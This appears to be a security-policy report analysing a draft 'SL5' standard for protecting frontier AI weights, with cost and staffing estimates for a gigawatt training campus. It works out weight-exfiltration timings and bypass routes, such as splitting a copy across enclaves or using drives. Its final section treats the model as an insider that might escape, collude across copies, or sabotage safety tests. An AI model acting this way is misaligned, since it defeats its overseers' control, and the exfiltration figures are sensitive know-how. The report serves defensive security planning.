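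The standard's most ambitious requirements are for chips. In an ordinary server, a conventional processor called the host controls the accelerators and may be able to read their memory. Under the standard, the accelerator must be able to block that access. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could see them. The links between accelerators would be encrypted too. An attacker who took over the host would then get nothing useful, and the weights would no longer be exposed to cluster administrators during training.

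The task force judged in March that commercial accelerators fell short of this. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a protected part of the host's processor, and the makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Attackers might also leak data by running approved operations in an unapproved order. Possible remedies include fixing the order in advance or checking whole bundles of operations, but both are largely untested on frontier workloads.

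A developer can't add these features after buying the chips, so it has to ask the manufacturer for them before the design is final, years ahead of delivery. A small developer would have little influence over Nvidia's plans, so meeting this requirement probably depends on the biggest customers asking together.

### The cap on outbound data

The most original rule in the standard limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls the software can't raise it, and the limit works even if nobody has noticed the attack. The rule relies on a model's weights being far larger than its written answers.

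The draft lets each developer set the link's speed, so the figures here are illustrative. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (one million bits) a second, copying it out takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If each token of text takes 16 bits, the same link can carry 62,500 tokens a second. The 10,000 analysts imagined earlier, each asking 20 questions a day, would use less than 4% of that.

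A thief would compress the weights first. Developers often store weights at 4 bits each to save memory, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief might accept an even rougher copy at 2 bits. The table shows how compression and a looser cap change the result.

| Cap on outbound data | Text tokens a second | Time to copy at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 62,500 | 93 days | 46 days | 23 days |
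| 10 megabits | 625,000 | 9 days | 4.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits | 6.25 million | 22 hours | 11 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit | 62.5 million | 2.2 hours | 67 minutes | 33 minutes |

The 5-terabyte checkpoint used in earlier examples would take over a year to transfer at 1 megabit a second. But checkpoints are bulky because they often include data useful only for resuming training, which a thief could leave out.

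Even 93 days is not very long for an attacker who, by RAND's definition of SL5, can spend years on one operation. Keeping a 4-bit copy inside for a full year would require a cap of about 127 kilobits, or 7,900 tokens, a second. The cap works much better when someone also measures the traffic. If ordinary use takes up 4% of a 1-megabit link, a thief who fills the rest will be obvious. A thief who avoids attention by sending only as much as the ordinary traffic would need more than six years to take the 8-bit copy.

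Several things could undermine the cap:

- **Many enclaves.** If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1-megabit link, an attacker inside all of them could copy a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days.
- **AI agents.** Ten thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second would need 8 megabits a second, and at that speed the 8-bit weights could leave in under 12 days. The standard suggests keeping the agents' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results.
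- **Research on the model's internals.** A researcher might want the 10,000 numbers that one layer of the model produces for each token. At 16 bits each, a 1-megabit link would carry them for only six tokens a second. The standard therefore puts this research inside the enclave too.
- **Drives.** Staff move large files on physical media, which the cap doesn't touch. A corrupt custodian with a drive is faster than any link.

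Like any limit on outbound traffic, the cap does little to protect training methods. It also allows enough traffic for distillation, since a 1-megabit-per-second link can carry 5.4 billion tokens a day at full capacity.

### Sensitivity levels and two-person entry

Since most laboratories can't get clearances for their staff, the task force devised five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A job's level depends on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Staff at every level fill out a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but the employer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

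| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire, then periodic criminal checks and account audits | Ordinary nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More thorough vetting and monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Report travel, accept two-person approval |
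| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of sensitive work | Special custody rules, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

Entry rules are stricter than in most classified buildings. People at SenL-5 may enter a secure area, or Red Zone, unescorted, and everyone else needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

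The rule that only SenL-5 staff may enter Red Zones unescorted may be unworkable as written. Red Zones include every place where someone can reach the SL5 Network, so the San Francisco researcher's office is one. If 500 researchers used such offices, the laboratory would have to make them all weight custodians, which contradicts the aim of keeping custodians few, or escort them all day, which would need a large staff of custodians who did little else. A better rule might let SenL-3 or SenL-4 staff into offices unescorted and require SenL-5 only for the data halls.

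### How the rules compare with their sources

| Rule in the SL5 Standard | Government source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier | ICD 705 specifications | Copied |
| Two encryptors from different suppliers | NSA's Rule of Two | Copied |
| Guards respond within 5 minutes if protected material is left out | ICD 705 specifications allow 15 minutes if the site has an extra layer of protection | Stricter |
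| Vestibules at every entrance | ICD 705 specifications recommend one | Stricter |
| Radio shielding in every Red Zone | A government specialist decides for each SCIF | Stricter |
| Guarded conduit even for encrypted Weight Enclave traffic | Required only for unencrypted traffic | Stricter |
| Two people present in every Red Zone | Two-person integrity for Top Secret keys | Stricter |
| Signed code only on Weight Enclave accelerators | NIST lets each organisation choose which software needs signing | Stricter |
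| Encryptors that meet FIPS 140-3 level 3 | Type 1 devices, or NSA-approved commercial pairs | Loosened |
| SenL vetting | Government clearance | Loosened |
| Accreditation by the company | Accreditation by an intelligence agency's official | Loosened |
| Each Weight Enclave in one building | None | New |
| Hardware cap on outbound data | NIST requires organisations to prevent theft of data but sets no cap | New |
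| Screening of training data for attacks on the model | NIST's rules on malicious code | New |

The standard is generally stricter than the government rules where a company can solve the problem with money, and looser where those rules rest on legal authority or secret information. The extra walls and shielding can't fully make up for the looser requirements, because they don't stop a spy on the staff who is allowed inside.

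### A company that accredits itself

Under the SL5 Standard, the chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official. On a government project, the site security manager inspects the construction and reports violations to the people who approve the building. Under the standard, one person could both inspect the construction and approve the building.

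The officer also works for the company that wants the building open. If shielding work is three months late and a competitor has just released a better model, the chief executive can press the officer to sign anyway. Under ICD 705, someone other than the accrediting official decides on waivers, which helps guard against this kind of pressure. The SL5 Standard has no equivalent separation.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the June edition, includes the question of whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance". An outside auditor would be a sensible first improvement, but auditors who depend on the company for fees also have reason to be lenient, and few private firms have experience with SCIFs, TEMPEST and AI clusters together.

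### What only a government can supply

The draft identifies three things that a private developer can't get by itself.

Private employers can't see intelligence records when they vet staff, and the task force doubts that their vetting is enough for SL5. It suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new laws as remedies.

Type 1 encryptors meet a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 level 3, and the task force says they may be preferable if the government cooperates. The task force has not decided whether the commercial devices are good enough against the strongest states.

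The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme has vetted suppliers make chips, and private companies can use it only for government contracts. It would probably not help with AI accelerators, because the most advanced ones come mainly from commercial factories in Taiwan. It could help with simpler parts, such as the device that enforces the cap on outbound data.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies how the government might become involved. It examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that successful ones need capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The SL5 Standard supplies requirements but has no outside body to check on laboratories or punish those that fall short.

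Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to fill that gap:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

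These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Laboratories that adopted the SL5 Standard today would fall in the last row, and only if the government agreed to help. Authorisation for government suppliers would reach SL5 only in its strictest tier, for uses such as military decisions, and it would not cover a laboratory that kept its best model for internal research. A binding law is therefore the most likely way to get an outside check on the laboratories the standard is meant for. Its drawbacks are high costs, officials who may lack the expertise to keep the rules current, and companies that do the minimum to pass inspection.

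Some government help would not need a new law. Mitch and colleagues propose that the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run simulated attacks on laboratories, that agencies share classified warnings through one federal contact, and that the government screen laboratory staff much as it already screens transport workers. Nevo goes further, proposing a national programme to make SL5 possible. The version published by IFP, a Washington think tank, would involve the NSA, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. According to that version, a leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines, far too many to check. This is a good argument for the Weight Enclave, which is meant to hold as little software as possible.

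### Doubts and rival designs

Published criticism of the draft is scarce, and the most useful list of its weaknesses is the task force's own. Besides the questions already mentioned, the task force asks whether any long-distance link can be secured against a state attacker. If none can, offices in other cities would have to close or rely on couriers, and training across several sites would be even harder. The task force also doesn't know how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

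A more general objection is that security this strict would slow a laboratory so much that a less careful competitor would overtake it. The task force proposes preparing now and switching SL5 on only when the danger justifies the burden. But a laboratory would face that decision just when slowing down would hurt it most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also predicts that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research. Laboratories might then be able to adopt it only after the period when it mattered most.

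RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower design that could be ready sooner, for SL5 data centers that only run finished models. One-way devices carry data in and out, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended. RAND believes developers could build these data centers now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use. Researchers who change their code every day could not work under those limits, so the design does not replace the SL5 Standard for training. It might still suit a government customer that would otherwise host a company's weights on its own machines.

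Government standard-setters are interested but have not adopted the draft. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), Thiergart presented the standard, Cosio presented AI705, a companion adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, and RAND presented a standard for the less demanding SL3. A few days later NIST released its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which uses experience from supercomputing to look for security gaps in AI data centres. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the NIST draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

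The task force now plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier laboratories. The research topics MATS lists for the project include measuring how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Those measurements would show more clearly than another draft of the standard whether a laboratory could adopt SL5 and remain productive enough.

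## What classified practice would demand of a one-gigawatt training campus

Nobody has yet applied SCIF walls, escorts and two-person rules to a site as big as those where developers now train their models. The rough estimates below are for a hypothetical campus that uses all three and has one gigawatt of computing equipment. Every assumption is stated so that readers can substitute their own.

### The campus

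The closest real site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and company filings, estimates in *Colossus 2* that the site had 946 megawatts of IT power (the capacity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling) in August 2026 and had cost $35.8 billion. By the end of November it had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, the most of any known AI data centre. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

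At 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 had about 440,000 Nvidia accelerators, or 465 per megawatt. Meta's site at Aiken has about 450 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Colossus 2 began as a million-square-foot property on 100 acres, according to Baxtel's trade directory entry *xAI*, but the site has since added buildings, so its floor area is probably larger now.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
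|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | Slightly more than Colossus 2 in August 2026 |
| Total power, with cooling | 1,200 to 1,400 MW | Epoch AI's usual allowances |
| Accelerators | 450,000 | 450 per megawatt |
| Buildings | Three, with 93,000 square metres of floor in total | Colossus 2's original property |
| Accelerator halls | One per building, 32,000 square metres in total | 8,000 racks at 4 square metres each, including aisles (a guess) |
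| Construction time | 16 months | Colossus 2, from land clearing to 946 MW |
| Construction workers | 4,000 at the peak | A guess |

The campus would have ten times as many processors as El Capitan, the largest publicly known classified machine. Its one-gigawatt capacity would be 33 times the 30 megawatts that El Capitan used in its speed test. Data centres typically use only 60% to 80% of their capacity, and at that rate the campus would use 20 to 27 times as much power as El Capitan.

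### Securing the campus or only the halls

Making the whole campus a SCIF would require a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling around each of the three buildings, not just a fence around the site. If each building were square and 10 metres high, the shells would have a total area of about 207,000 square metres. Shells around the three halls alone, at 6 metres high, would total about 71,000 square metres. The SL5 Standard requires radio shielding in every protected area, so protecting only the halls would take about a third as much shielding.

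The bigger saving is in people. If each entire building were a protected area, its loading docks, offices and pump rooms would need escorts, phone bans and two-person entry, even though most people who work there never need to touch a server.

Securing only the halls saves less when one training run uses the entire campus, because every hall holds weights. But a campus may have several tenants. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and none of them would want the others' staff near its weights. Separate halls with separate access lists would suit such a site much better than one shared perimeter.

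The right choice also depends on the threat. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets a developer choose which ICD 705 rules to apply based on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, AI systems that act on their own and the theft of methods. A halls-only shell protects secrets but leaves the chillers and substations outside, so a saboteur could stop a training run without getting near the weights. The best compromise is probably to apply full SCIF rules to the halls and protect everything else with fences, guards and backup equipment.

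### Pipes and power lines

About 24 tonnes of water a second would have to flow through the campus to carry away a gigawatt of heat, if the water warms by 10°C on the way. That would take about ten pipes a metre wide to bring the water in and ten more to take it out.

Cooling with outside air would require far larger openings. If the air warmed by 15°C and moved at 5 metres a second, the intakes alone would have to cover about 11,000 square metres, a third of the halls' floor area, all of it behind steel bars. An isolated hall therefore needs liquid cooling, and any air it uses should circulate inside the shell.

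Metre-wide pipes are still a problem because each has about 13 times the area at which the SCIF specifications start requiring bars on vents and ducts, and a person could crawl through one that was drained for maintenance. A heat exchanger at the wall would solve this, since its plates let heat through but leave no passage. The metal would also need grounding or a non-conductive section, as in any SCIF.

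The chillers can stay outdoors, so the contractors who service them would never have to enter a data hall. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers for its first 200 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus might need about 600.

At 34,500 volts and 600 amps per circuit, the halls would need about 28 power circuits, or 56 with a full backup, but the preferred arrangement in the SCIF specifications is a single entry point. If the transformers stood outside the shell and supplied the halls at 415 volts, about 350 conductors of 4,000 amps each would cross it, and each crossing is a path for stray signals. Putting the transformers inside keeps the number of crossings down but brings electricians into the protected space. The least bad arrangement seems to be a separate transformer room with its own door, inside the shield but walled off from the servers.

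### Building it quickly

SpaceXAI cleared the land for Colossus 2 in late February 2025 and had the first 110,000 accelerators running by about October. The original Colossus took 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and a very large site can take longer, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Published estimates for planning, building and accrediting ordinary SCIF space run from 12 to 24 months, so accreditation could easily double the schedule of a builder as fast as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the full cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 million per megawatt a year. Each month a finished campus waited for approval would therefore cost about $700 million. A developer could avoid much of that cost by delaying its chip deliveries but would still lose the time.

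Construction security is hard at this scale. If 4,000 workers had to enter within two hours and guards took two minutes to check and search each one, the site would need 67 search lanes. Applying the strict rules only to the 1,000 workers who build the halls would reduce that to 17.

Data centre builders also often open a site in stages. Colossus 2 was running hundreds of thousands of accelerators in June 2026 while the roof of its third building was half finished. A developer that did the same under SCIF rules would have model weights in one hall and a large crew of uncleared builders next door. The developer could wait for the whole campus to be finished, or treat the construction site as hostile territory and start with the hall farthest from it.

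### How many people the repairs need

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, and stress tests run on it for many hours. Each machine has over 100 replaceable parts, and software uses the test results to suggest which one is faulty. A technician reseats or replaces that part, and the tests run again. If the machine keeps failing, expert technicians take over.

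The number of repair visits a day is roughly N × f / 365, where N is the number of accelerators and f is the share that fail each year. With 450,000 accelerators and a 5% failure rate, the campus would need about 62 visits a day. The 5% is a round number chosen for convenience, and published rates are higher.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, which comes to 8.2% per accelerator a year with eight accelerators to a server. The paper also estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, a much higher rate per GPU. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an Nvidia H100 at one per 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year.

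The table assumes that one fault needs one visit, that technicians work in pairs, and that a pair completes three visits in an eight-hour shift, including searches and paperwork.

| Source of the failure rate | Yearly rate | Hardware faults a day | Pairs needed per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round number | 5% | 62 | 7 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU run | 8.2% | 101 | 12 |
| Epoch AI, single H100 | 17.5% | 216 | 24 |
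| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000-GPU estimate, if 78% are hardware faults | 23% | 281 | 32 |

The rates count failures, and some failures need no visit. According to *Leto* (2026), ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware, and a smaller study put the share at 73%. But some machines need several visits, and monitoring removes others before they interrupt training. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a rate from IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing the vendor. That rate gives 37 to 92 faults a day if it counts servers, or 300 to 740 if it counts accelerators.

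Network links, power and cooling also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes Alibaba's monthly failure rate for network links, 0.057%. At that rate, one link per accelerator would add about eight repairs a day. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found about one facility fault, such as a power or cooling problem, for every three hardware faults in a ByteDance cluster. That ratio would add about 32 more repairs a day.

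At the 8.2% rate, technicians would make about 141 visits a day, which would take 16 pairs per shift. Filling each post around the clock takes about five people, so the site would need about 160 technicians. The SL5 Standard would require each of them to be a weight custodian or be escorted by one, but some of RAND's experts wanted only the low tens of people to have access to the weights.

The developer could reduce the number by having technicians only swap whole server trays inside, with repairs done elsewhere. Each pair might then manage ten swaps a shift. If the power and cooling equipment were also outside the shell, five pairs per shift would be enough, or about 50 people in all. Staff would have to remove each tray's drives before it left the hall. Fifty is still more than some experts would accept, and the total would be about 110 at the highest failure rate in the table.

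*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that every repaired machine must pass before it returns to work. The test slows repairs but doesn't add many staff, because nobody has to stand beside the machine. Dependence on vendors is a bigger problem. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mainly on the accelerator maker's service schedule, and escorts and background checks would lengthen that wait.

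Slow repairs would add little to the cost, however. At $8.5 billion a year for 450,000 accelerators, one idle accelerator costs about $52 a day. If security added a full day to each of 101 daily repairs, and each repair idled eight accelerators, the cost would be about $15 million a year, or 0.2% of the total. The developer can easily afford the delay if it has spare machines ready, but people it trusts near the weights are scarce.

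Some faults require investigation as well as a hardware swap. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that were miscalculating, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case they found 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, that had jumped to absurd values. Engineers have to look at the weights to find a fault like this. The SL5 Standard bans interactive coding where the weights are, so a developer would need approved diagnostic tools in place before the first such fault.

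### Training across buildings and sites

Salpekar and colleagues say that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. If the SL5 Standard's limit of one facility per Weight Enclave means one building, the campus would have three enclaves that are not allowed to connect directly, so they could not share a training run. Amazon's site in Indiana, which has 30 data centres according to Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans*, would be split even further. The next version of the standard should probably let neighbouring buildings form one enclave.

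Encrypting the network between buildings with ordinary encryptors would be impractical. Meta's network has 1/2.8 as much capacity between buildings as within them. If each of 150,000 accelerators in a building had a 400-gigabit connection, a network with the same ratio would need about 27,000 of the fastest government encryptors per building. The realistic option is guarded conduit, together with the encryption between chips that the SL5 Standard calls for manufacturers to provide.

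Training across separate sites requires sending gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights, between them. In the method that Salpekar and colleagues describe, groups of thousands of GPUs each train on different data and exchange gradients after every step, which takes about 20 seconds. With two sites, a model of two trillion weights and 16 bits per gradient, each site would add up its own gradients and send the total, 4 terabytes, to the other.

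Averaged over the step, that is 1.6 terabits a second each way. If the chips could wait only two seconds for the data, the link would need 16 terabits a second, or 20 of the fastest encryptors in parallel. With two in series at each end, the total would be 80. They would be expensive, but their cost would be small compared with that of a $36 billion campus.

Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then exchange only the accumulated changes. Researchers are still testing how long sites can go between exchanges before the model gets worse. The table shows the effect on the link's average speed and how long a thief would need to send out a 2-terabyte copy of the weights at that speed.

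| Sites exchange | Average traffic each way | Encryptors side by side | Time to copy out the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 terabits a second | Two of the fastest | 10 seconds |
| Every 100 steps | 16 gigabits | One KG-142 | 17 minutes |
| Every 1,000 steps | 1.6 gigabits | Two TACLANE-FLEX | 2.8 hours |
| Every 1,000 steps, compressed to 4 bits | 400 megabits | One TACLANE-FLEX | 11 hours |

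Exchanging data less often solves the encryption problem, but the model can still be stolen. Each exchange is about as big as the model, so a link that can carry one exchange can carry a stolen copy in about the same time. If hardware capped a site's outbound link at 1 megabit a second, a single uncompressed exchange would take about a year.

The difference in traffic between training and ordinary use can also help verify international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the external connections of small groups of chips so that they could run a trained model but not join a large training run. Inspectors could then check that a country was not secretly training a large model. The same limit on an isolated site would prevent its owner from splitting a training run between that site and others.

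The SL5 Standard suggests, as a speculative way around this, that sites doing reinforcement learning exchange their updates once a day on encrypted drives. A 90-day run between two sites would require about 180 drives, each of which might contain enough information to reconstruct the model. For now, a developer that wants isolation should plan to train on one campus.

### Serving customers

The SL5 Standard allows no publicly accessible systems on the isolated network, but most developers pay for their chips by selling access to their models. Amazon's Indiana campus, for example, runs Anthropic's services. An isolated campus that served no customers would cost $8.5 billion a year, which would have to come from another source.

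If the developer served 50 million people from the isolated halls, and each person asked ten questions a day and got 500 tokens per answer, the model would send out 250 billion tokens a day. At 16 bits per token, that is about 46 megabits a second, enough to transfer the whole 2-terabyte model every four days. An outbound cap would have to be at least that high. A thief who added 5% to the normal traffic could copy out the whole model in 80 days.

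Dividing the service among 40 sites would cut each site's traffic to about 1.2 megabits a second, so copying the weights from one site would take at least 160 days. But each site would hold a complete copy of the model, with its own custodians, technicians and drives, and an attacker would need to find only one weak site.

Serving the public also lets strangers send the model anything they like. A classified gateway can reject messages that don't fit a fixed format, but customers' questions don't have one. Some users will try to make the model misbehave, and a flaw in the software that handles their questions could give an attacker a way in.

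The practical approach is to keep the best model inside the isolated campus and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres. This works as long as the weaker model is much less valuable to a thief. Competition makes that hard, because customers will go to whichever company sells them the best model. A developer that held back its best model for a year could lose the revenue that pays for the campus. If the model it sells is only a few months behind, isolation protects only a few months' lead.

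### A threat from inside the machines

The rules for classified networks protect secrets from spies, hackers and disloyal employees. A training cluster may also have to contain the model itself, if the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked an outside company during a test. The SL5 Standard treats a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a form of insider threat, but its first version has no measures specific to that threat. According to the standard, defences against hostile states will probably also address much of it.

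Security specialists have started to take the problem seriously. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Studying how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the writers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so their interest in the subject is partly commercial.

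Several classified practices work as well against a model as against a person. A hardware cap on outbound data limits how much of the weights either can copy out, and the lack of an outside connection keeps an AI agent from attacking anyone else's systems.

Some controls on classified networks assume that the insider is human. Clearance investigators look at debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and a model has none of these. Two-person approval assumes that two people are unlikely to collude, but two copies of one model would probably make the same choice. At least one approver should therefore be a person or, failing that, a model from a different developer.

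Need-to-know is also harder to apply, because the model has to run on the machines that hold its weights, and a developer that wants it to automate research will give it code, data and experiments as well. Even if agents run their experiments outside the Weight Enclave, some of what they write will eventually go through review and enter the enclave. If thousands of agents write code all day, human reviewers can read only a small part of it before signing.

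A model that never escapes can still do damage, for example by writing subtly faulty safety tests or weakening the code that trains its successor. Air gaps and walls do not prevent this.

On a campus with 600 chillers and a gigawatt of power equipment, software controls the temperature and the electrical load, and someone may want an AI agent to manage both more efficiently. An agent with that access could destroy hardware or shut down a training run. The developer should keep the cooling and power controls on a separate network that its research agents cannot reach, and let only people change the safety limits.
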